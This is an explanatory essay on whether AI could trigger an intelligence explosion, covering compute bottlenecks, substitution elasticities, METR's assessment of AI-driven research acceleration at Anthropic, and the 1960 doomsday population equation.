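Acceleration can also start and later stop. Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a ratio that, like Yudkowsky's k, must be above 1 for gains to build on themselves. The ratio is how much a gain in AI raises later research productivity, divided by how fast research gets harder.

In Burtsev's basic model, buying more chips or hiring more researchers speeds up a company's progress but does not change the number. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence of an intelligence explosion. An explosion could also begin without anyone noticing, because gains grow very slowly when the number is only just above 1. The time needed to develop each new model also limits how fast gains can grow. If the number is 1.5 and each new model takes six months, the effect of a gain can grow by at most half every six months, however much the company spends.

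The number can be above 1 for the whole field even if it is below 1 for every laboratory. Suppose each unit of progress at either of two rival laboratories leads to 0.7 units of further progress there and 0.4 at the other, which learns from it. Neither could sustain an explosion alone, but together they get 1.1 units of further progress from each unit. This fits Hanson's picture of shared innovation, though it would produce the acceleration that he doubted a single project could achieve.

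A temporary spurt is likely because AI will probably help with some parts of research more than others. Imagine a training process with two stages, which use 10 and 90 units of compute. AI learns to improve only the second stage and halves the compute it needs every three months. The total falls from 100 units to 55, then to 32.5 and then to 21.25. Efficiency rises by a factor of 1.8 in the first three months, 1.7 in the next three and 1.5 in the three after that. The gains shrink because the first stage still uses 10 units, and the total can never fall below that. Progress would pick up again only if AI began to improve the first stage too.

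Even if AI helps with every part of the research, acceleration can end because there is a ceiling on what one approach to building AI can achieve. Burtsev supposes that research gets harder without limit as AI approaches this ceiling. Burtsev's number must then fall below 1 before AI reaches the ceiling, unless AI's usefulness to researchers also grows without limit. A new architecture or a scientific discovery could raise the ceiling and allow progress to accelerate again.

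Acceleration may also affect only some kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near future than a broad one. It would occur in fields such as algorithms, mathematics and programming, where a computer can quickly check the results.

A narrow acceleration leads to a broad one only if better algorithms keep making AI more useful elsewhere. Suppose three doublings of algorithmic efficiency take twelve, nine and seven months, but add 10, 6 and 3 per cent to what AI contributes to the economy. Algorithmic progress is accelerating, but the growth of AI's contribution falls from 10 per cent a year to about 5. This could happen if most work required data or experience that better algorithms could not supply. But a narrow system might also discover how to make models learn new kinds of work from very few examples, which could quickly turn the narrow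 acceleration into a broad one.

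## Whether computing power limits the explosion

A software-only explosion would not have to wait for new chips, so it could be much faster than one that depends on building factories. But the chips a company already owns must run the AI researchers, their experiments and the training of each new model. Even a high return to research would not help much if the researchers had too few experiments to learn from. An explosion occurred in about half of Tadepalli's simulations, but they leave out shortages of compute for experiments and training.

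### Complements and substitutes

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, as trains can for buses. They are complements if each needs the other, like buses and drivers. A company with ten buses gains almost nothing from its thousandth driver. Economists describe the cases in between with a constant-elasticity production function, which for AI research can take this form:

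Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the speed of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour. The halves give the two inputs equal weight. The exponent ρ (rho) expresses how easily one input can replace the other. They are perfect substitutes if ρ is 1 and complements if ρ is below 0. Many studies instead report the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−ρ), which is below 1 for complements.

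Suppose K and L both start at 1, so Y is also 1, and labour then grows while compute stays fixed. With ρ = −1, the formula becomes 2/(1 + 1/L), which never exceeds 2 however large L gets. For any negative ρ, the cap is 2^(−1/ρ). At ρ = 0, the "Cobb-Douglas" case, Y is the square root of KL, so there is no cap, and ten times the labour gives about 3.2 times the speed.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Speed with 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited labour |
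|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No cap |

A thousandfold increase in labour is realistic. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that once AI reaches expert level at about today's running costs, one leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands of people. For a thousandfold increase, the table's exponents give a speed between 2 and 32 times today's.

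The caps also depend on the equal weights. With ρ = −0.2, giving compute a weight of two thirds lowers the cap from 32 to 7.6, and giving it one third raises the cap to 243. A company also could not stay at its cap for long, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while its research effort no longer grew.

### Davidson's replies

Nobody had measured ρ for AI research, so the early debate relied on estimates from other industries. Epoch AI cited a US manufacturing study that found an elasticity of 0.7, which means a ρ of about −0.4 and a cap of about six times today's speed. Davidson answers this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which means caps between about 2 and 100 times today's speed, but he thinks these estimates are a poor guide to AI.

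In such studies, the ratio of labour to capital often changes by a factor of only about two. The studies also vary the number of workers, not how clever or fast they are. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its average one.

Labour can also become a better substitute over time. A factory that takes on a thousand extra workers tomorrow has no machines for them, but in ten years it can redesign its production around them. Long-run estimates of ρ are therefore closer to 0. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. They could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, or concentrate on improvements that need few experiments, and only one of these approaches has to work.

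Davidson also argues that research needs experiments rather than compute as such. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic could object that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and those get bigger as the models do. Davidson replies that over the past ten years training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, so the number of such experiments the world could run fell, yet algorithms improved no more slowly.

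If ρ were −0.4, even trillions of superintelligent researchers could not make AI software improve more than about six times as fast as it does now. Based on conversations with AI researchers, Davidson finds any cap below 10 implausible and expects ρ to be between −0.2 and 0. He concludes that compute would probably not hold back the early stages of an explosion. But with a thousand times the labour, progress would already be three times as fast if ρ were 0 as it would be if ρ were −0.2.

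He tentatively puts the probability of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40 per cent. He defines an explosion as effective compute rising at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware.

### What AI companies bought

A few months later, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from AI companies' choices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the two are substitutes, companies should buy enough extra compute that its share of the research budget grows. If they are complements, its share should shrink. For example, if the relative price of compute halved, a company would use six times as much compute per employee with an elasticity of 2.58, but only 1.4 times as much with an elasticity of 0.5.

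Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the rental price of chips, allowing for fixed differences between the companies. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so compute and labour looked like good substitutes.

They then repeated the estimate on the assumption that research needs experiments near the size of the largest training runs. Experiments of that size have become more expensive, because training runs have grown faster than chips have become cheaper. The new estimate of the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would make labour and large experiments perfect complements, so extra researchers would achieve nothing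 without extra experiments.

If labour and compute are substitutes, progress accelerates when λ is greater than β, as in the Jones model. If they are complements, it accelerates only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. In the Cobb-Douglas case with equal weights, labour counts for half as much, so the return to research must be above 2 instead of 1.

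Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right. The first has better data, but allowing for the size of training runs completely changed the result, which should not have happened if the first version were correctly specified.

The data are weak in both versions. Headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The biggest gap is research compute, which Whitfill and Wu set at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company can run, so the elasticity in the second version depends only on changes in headcount. The ratio is also doubtful, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments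 the rest. If the true ratio changed over time, it could distort both results, though an error of the same factor every year would not affect them.

AI companies could settle much of this question by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest the cheaper method of asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, still described the evidence as mixed.

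### Improvements that need larger training runs

Compute could also limit progress after the experiments are over, if the best ideas help only in training runs that a company cannot afford. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence for this when they tried to explain the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that training efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

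Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the change to the modern type of network, reduced it by a factor of 7.9 on small models. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

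Much larger gains appeared when they varied the scale. They compared the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with the LSTM, a common type before 2017. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Extending these trends to the amount of compute typical of notable models in 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The change to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and amount of text for a factor of 3.7, and everything else for a factor of only 2.6.

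The extrapolation is long, since the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million adjustable numbers and a typical notable model of 2023 used roughly ten thousand times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on better data and did not study methods introduced after 2023. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had found little sign that gains depend on scale, but it fitted curves to published results from many different models. Training the two kinds of network side by side is a more direct test, at least for small models.

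If the finding holds for large models, measured progress in algorithms is partly a result of buying more chips. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of modern models that use more compute each year. The models' efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year, while their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two. This weakens Davidson's reply about the past ten years. Efficiency may have kept rising because companies were scaling up the transformer, invented in 2017, and not because researchers managed well with fewer large experiments.

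Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a simple formula, in which A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute and C is capability:

C = min(A, T) · T

Suppose compute (T) stays at 10. As the quality of the algorithms (A) rises from 1 to 10, capability rises from 10 to 100. If A then rises to 1,000, capability remains at 100, because there is not enough compute to use the better algorithms. Doubling T to 20 would then raise capability to 400. An AI that improved its own algorithms a hundredfold might gain nothing until more chips arrived, but each delivery would then raise capability more than it would have before the improvement.

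How much a company can gain from software alone may also depend on how many chips it starts with. As *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out, if progress depends on scale, the same innovations can increase capability much more at a company with a bigger training budget.

In reply to their own example, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected to have more compute every year. Researchers with a fixed supply would look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. An AI told to improve itself on fixed hardware would have the same incentive. We can't tell from past progress how many such algorithms there are to find.

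### How much of the progress is better data

In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI reassessed the evidence on software progress. His best guess was that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Earlier estimates of the return to research had assumed a fall of about threefold. Assuming tenfold instead would roughly double those estimates, making an explosion look more likely.

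But Ho doubts that new algorithms could explain such a rate. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at tenfold a year the later model would be about a million times as efficient. Their designs don't differ enough to make that plausible. Ho thinks better data explains much of the gain and scale-dependent algorithms another large part.

Developers used to train models on raw text from the web. They now filter it heavily and add text written by other models. A small model can also learn from the answers of a larger one, called its teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. Figures like this overstate software progress because they usually leave out the compute used to train the teacher. The method reduces the compute needed for an existing ability, but it doesn't by itself produce a model better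 than the teacher.

Data could also become a limit. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. People may also find it hard to write useful demonstrations for a system that is better than they are. In mathematics and programming, developers get around this by having models attempt problems and learn from whether the answers are right. This method may suit AI research, because an AI can test a change to a training program quickly. It suits biology less, because feedback there is often slow, noisy and expensive. Making data this way also uses chips, so it adds to the demand for compute.

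Better data may still offer a way past the training bottleneck. Ho observed that AI had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely explanation. After the reassessment, Ho considered an explosion less likely than before but still possible, and gave about a 15 per cent chance of a 100,000-fold gain in software within a year. In the Forethought note, Davidson gave a range of 10 to 40 per cent for nearly the same event, so their estimates are closer than their opposite views of the bottleneck suggest.

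That event would require less acceleration if Ho is right about the current pace. A 100,000-fold gain is five years of progress at tenfold a year, but more than ten years at threefold a year. A cap of about six times today's speed would barely allow the event at the tenfold pace and would rule it out at the threefold pace.

### Chips, power and construction

If software cannot improve far on a fixed stock of chips, the speed of a takeoff depends on how quickly companies can add to the stock. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long a company must wait for compute at different levels of investment:

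| What the company must do | Investment in compute | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

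Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait for new compute. OpenAI then had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and that stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but the longer waits would delay this to about 2035. A company in a hurry can build faster, as xAI did when it built its Colossus data centre in 122 days. But an explosion lasting less than a year would usually end before a data centre ordered at its start was ready.

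Investors also limit how fast computing power grows, because a company that multiplied its compute by a thousand in one step could lose an enormous amount of money if the resulting AI disappointed. Epoch AI expects investors to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, see what it earns, and then decide about the next. Longer construction times delay each of these decisions.

The world's supply of computing power was still growing quickly in 2026. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. They also cite The Economist's figures showing that local opposition in the United States led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over the past three years were worth $85 billion. The largest technology companies now spend far more than that on data centres in a single year, so opposition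 has not yet limited the total supply much.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in compute would affect AI progress. It measures progress by the "time horizon" used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. The time horizon is the length of task an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In the paper's model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Under OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028, AI reaches a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. If the AI must succeed 80 per cent of the time, the delay is seven years.

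The model treats compute as the only input to better algorithms, so it rules out a software explosion by assumption. It shows how much a shortage of chips would slow progress on algorithms if extra AI researchers could not make up for it, but it doesn't test whether they could.

### Running out of GDP

Even if companies can build fast enough, they may not be able to keep paying. Cunningham and colleagues credit their co-author, the economist Basil Halperin, with the argument that AI investment could "run out of GDP". Spending on AI has grown far faster than the economy and cannot do so forever.

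Suppose the world spends $500 billion a year on AI compute, out of $100 trillion in output. If that spending doubles every year while output grows by 3 per cent, AI compute would take up about 7 per cent of output after four years and all of it after eight. Long before then, spending growth would have to slow to roughly the growth rate of the economy. If a dollar also buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, growth in the compute that companies buy would fall from 2.8-fold a year to 1.44-fold. Under the proportional rule of Whitfill and colleagues, AI would then improve at about a third of its earlier rate.

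This ceiling rises if AI speeds up economic growth and the extra output pays for more chips. AI would have to raise output a great deal within a few years to sustain the present growth of compute. But in a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

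## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Companies that build AI report much larger gains from it than those executives do. METR did the most thorough outside check so far, examining Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

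METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of access to the company. According to the news site Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

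The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and includes models that the company has not released. METR found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The true uncertainty is wider than this interval. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

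METR also relied on the interviews and on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though METR said it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration but thought other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

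Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but had not doubled its speed. According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty, but a doubling is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

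### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could say where the redactions affected its conclusions. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

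Outsiders can therefore see that the scores rose faster but cannot check why. METR's figure of 80 per cent is a judgement, and most of the reasons for it are not public. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) points to one researcher whose preferred explanation appears in the assessment only as "[redacted non-AI factor]", so outsiders cannot judge whether it is right.

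The hidden evidence could also make the case for acceleration stronger than it looks. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. METR has an interest in keeping its access, and acknowledged that criticising redactions could put it at risk.

### Cotra's tenfold speed-up

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if overall progress has doubled, researchers must have sped up by much more than that. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

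The first step is to separate the contributions of algorithms and training compute to effective compute, which is the product of the two. Training compute did not grow any faster than before, so better algorithms must account for the whole acceleration. If algorithms and compute used to contribute equally, algorithms must now improve three times as fast for overall progress to double, because the average of 3 and 1 is 2. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds of progress, they need to improve only 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

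Researchers also need experiments to find better algorithms. Cotra assumes the Cobb-Douglas case from the previous section, in which the speed of algorithmic progress is the square root of the product of labour and experiment compute. With no extra experiment compute, a speed-up of 2 to 3 times therefore requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, AI has to help more than it did at the start just to maintain that pace. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about tenfold, while calling it very uncertain. A tenfold speed-up here means researchers get ten days of work done each day, which is more than they would achieve by hiring ten times as many people.

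Each step magnifies any error in the one before. With equal contributions from algorithms and compute, the first two steps turn an overall speed-up of 2 into a labour speed-up of 9. An overall speed-up of 1.4 would give a labour speed-up of only about 3, and an overall speed-up of 3 would give 25. The square root is also an assumption. A threefold gain in algorithms would take about 22 times the labour if labour and experiment compute were complements with a ρ of −0.4, but only 6 times if they were easy substitutes with a ρ of 0.5.

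Better algorithms may also have come from something other than AI labour. Anthropic may have run more experiments, bought better data or hired more people. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Cotra notes that a tenfold speed-up matches Anthropic staff's own estimates. In informal polls on the company's chat system, their average answer was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October. But they voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

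A few months earlier, Kwa (2026), also of METR, had estimated that doubling the pace of research would take only about a 3.5-fold labour speed-up. Kwa gives labour slightly more weight than Cotra does and does not adjust separately for training compute or for ideas getting harder to find. Both estimates are for a doubling, so the difference between 3.5 and 10 comes entirely from their assumptions.

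### Lines of code and self-reports

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there merged eight times as much code a day into the company's shared software as in 2024. By May, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of that code. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Engineers have also found they cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody has audited these figures and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

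Kwa estimated how much researchers' output rises when they produce eight times as much code. If they used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with that, a Cobb-Douglas model implies that their output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The answer barely changes if coding and other work are complements or substitutes. If they are strong complements, researchers would have moved most of their coding time to other work, so AI must have made coding more than twenty times as fast for them to produce that much code. If they are close substitutes, researchers now spend nearly all their time coding, and each hour produces only four or five times as much code as before.

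This reasoning assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is now 1.8 times as long for the same purpose, Kwa's estimate falls to about 2. People also ask AI for programs they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, and some of these add little to research. Kwa settles on about 2.5, though others at METR disagree. An estimate of 2.5 would make research as a whole about 1.7 times as fast, by the formula behind the estimate of 3.5.

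The same trial is the best reason to distrust self-reports, because it shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI is speeding them up or slowing them down. The developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them about 20 per cent slower. They were inexperienced with the tools, which have since improved greatly, so the result is weak evidence about how AI affects the speed of Anthropic's researchers today.

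METR has found it hard to repeat the experiment because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Their reluctance suggests the tools now help, but it leaves researchers relying on surveys. In one survey, METR (2026) found that the median reported gain was 3x in speed but only 1.4x to 2x in the value of people's work. Value rises less than speed if people spend some of the time they save on less important tasks.

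The fourfold gain that Anthropic's research staff reported in March 2026 is also doubtful. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers what it would mean if AI were as valuable to the company as having its technical staff do four hours' work in every hour without AI, including meetings and thinking. The post calls a gain of that size very unlikely. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk.

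### Running experiments and choosing them

AI is very good at carrying out some experiments. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The speedup depends on how inefficient the original program is, so this result does not mean that real training became 52 times as fast. The task also has a goal fixed in advance and a result that a computer can check.

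In another project, Claude agents had to work out how a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97 per cent of it in 800 combined hours and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

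Anthropic also tested judgement, using another copy of Claude to compare models' suggested next steps with those its researchers had taken. At 129 moments when a researcher had taken an investigation in an unhelpful direction, Claude rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the best model of five months earlier. Anthropic chose these moments because the researchers had gone wrong, so the result does not show that the model has better judgement than they do. At 127 other moments, when the researchers had chosen well, Claude rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 per cent of the time.

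In November 2026, METR updated its time-horizon measure to include longer and more open-ended tasks, and found models weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff did not consider any of the models' designs useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. AECI scores come from well-specified tasks, so research ability need not be rising twice as fast even if the scores are.

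These results are compatible with Claude's success at running experiments, because a model can answer someone else's question efficiently and still be poor at deciding which questions are worth asking. AI can also speed up an employee without meeting that employee's standard, since correcting a draft often takes less time than writing one.

### A late catch-up

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, may be a simpler explanation for the acceleration at Anthropic. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index had already begun to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when developers had just introduced these models. Epoch AI also found an acceleration on three of the four measures it studied and linked it to reasoning models.

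The break in 2024 came almost entirely from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no break until late 2025, when their scores also began to rise about twice as fast. Nobody credited AI coding agents with the 2024 break, because the agents were not yet good enough. On this view, Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale training in reasoning a year after OpenAI.

This would explain why METR's figure drops to 1.4 when it includes all developers, since OpenAI's earlier acceleration makes the field's previous pace look faster. It also fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. But it does not explain why METR still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI after seeing internal data on training. Better training could have started the acceleration, with AI assistance continuing it.

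Part of the rise may also come from a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a jump at Mythos with no change of pace before or after it, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by a pace 1.63 times as fast as before also fits quite well. If this second fit is right, AI's lasting contribution is smaller than the headline figure suggests.

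### Compounding or a one-time gain

Even if AI has doubled the pace of research, it is unclear whether the pace will keep rising. Companies may have gained a one-time speedup by switching from writing code by hand to supervising agents, or each new model may speed up work on its successor by more than the last one did. Either could produce the same scores up to October 2026. The doubling is also an average over a year, and there are too few models to show clearly whether the pace was still rising at the end of that year.

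The table shows how the next year might differ. According to dprkay, scores on METR's chart now rise by about 29 points a year, which implies a rate of about 15 a year before the acceleration. The table rounds the current pace to 30.

| What happens | Pace in October 2026 (points a year) | Pace in October 2027 (points a year) | Gain over the year (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores jumped once, and the old pace has resumed | 15 | 15 | 15 |
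| AI raised research productivity once | 30 | 21 | 25 |
| The doubled pace holds | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| The pace doubles again | 30 | 60 | 43 |

The second row applies the Jones model to a case where research effort and algorithmic efficiency were both tripling every year, and AI then quadrupled research effort, which doubled the pace of progress. If AI never helps more than that, the pace falls from double its old level to 1.4 times after a year and 1.2 times after two, because the easy ideas run out sooner. For simplicity, the calculation attributes the whole score to better software.

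To hold the doubled pace in the same model, research effort would therefore have to grow ninefold a year instead of threefold, so AI's contribution would have to triple every year. Even a steady rise in scores of 30 points a year would be evidence that newer models help researchers much more than older ones do, but it would not show self-sustaining acceleration, because the pace would not be rising.

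Cotra warns that simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Compounding therefore remains possible, but the finding does not show that the loop has passed the threshold of about 15 per cent more research effort per index point.

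A year's total may not be enough to tell the rows of the table apart. METR's present interval of 1.5 to 2.8 corresponds to roughly 23 to 42 points a year, which includes the second and third rows and almost reaches the fourth. Comparing the two halves of the year would be more informative. If the pace doubles again, scores should rise by about 18 points in the first six months and 25 in the next six. After a one-time gain in productivity, they should rise less in the second half than in the first.

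Other companies' results would also help show why Anthropic sped up. If it was catching up on reasoning, its pace should level off, and reasoning should not speed OpenAI up a second time. If AI assistance is compounding, other developers with equally good agents should speed up too. The most direct evidence would come from giving some research teams each new model and others the previous one, then comparing their productivity.

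## How far growth could go on Earth and beyond it

Even if AI's gains compound, they cannot do so for ever in a finite world. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published an equation for human population growth that included no limits. They calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

### The doomsday equation

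The three started from the idea that people, unlike fruit flies in a milk bottle, can communicate and work together against nature. A larger population might therefore grow faster instead of slower. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the date. The curve solves Sandberg's growth equation with φ at about 2, and each doubling takes about half the time left before the final date. The curve's typical error was only 7 per cent. Von Foerster and his colleagues reckoned that Napoleon could have used the same method to predict the date to within 30 years. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* reported that von Foerster wanted to draw attention to population growth, which he thought people should control, and did not expect infinitely many people.

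The date has now passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive. Accounts differ on when the population stopped following the curve, mainly because some are based on its growth rate and others on its size. In *1960*, Alexander (2019) dates the change to the 1960s, when growth began to slow. Had the population followed the curve, its growth rate would have kept rising and passed 2 per cent a year in the late 1970s. But Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still slightly above the curve in 1994, and it did not fall visibly below until about 2000. The gap then widened quickly. The equation gives 10.9 billion people for 2010, when there were 7 billion, and 96 billion for the start of 2025.

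The equation failed because birth rates fell as people became richer, so more output no longer led to more people. *End of the world in 2026?* instead blames the missing assumption of finite resources. The equation does lack that assumption, but people did not run out of food or room. A feedback loop can stop long before it reaches a physical limit if one of its links breaks. Alexander suggests that AI might restore the link between output and growth in the number of researchers, because it could turn money into researchers.

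The failed forecast is only weak evidence against a long period of accelerating growth, but a good fit doesn't show when the pattern will end. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko used data up to 2023 and still found a hyperbolic pattern beginning around 1700, with the fitted curve now reaching infinity in 2030.

### Chips, factories and robots

AI could also design better chips, which would run more AI researchers, and it could control robots that build more chip factories. In the widest feedback loop, robots would build mines, power plants, factories and more robots. Forethought calls this an industrial explosion. Unlike a software explosion, it would not need new ideas.

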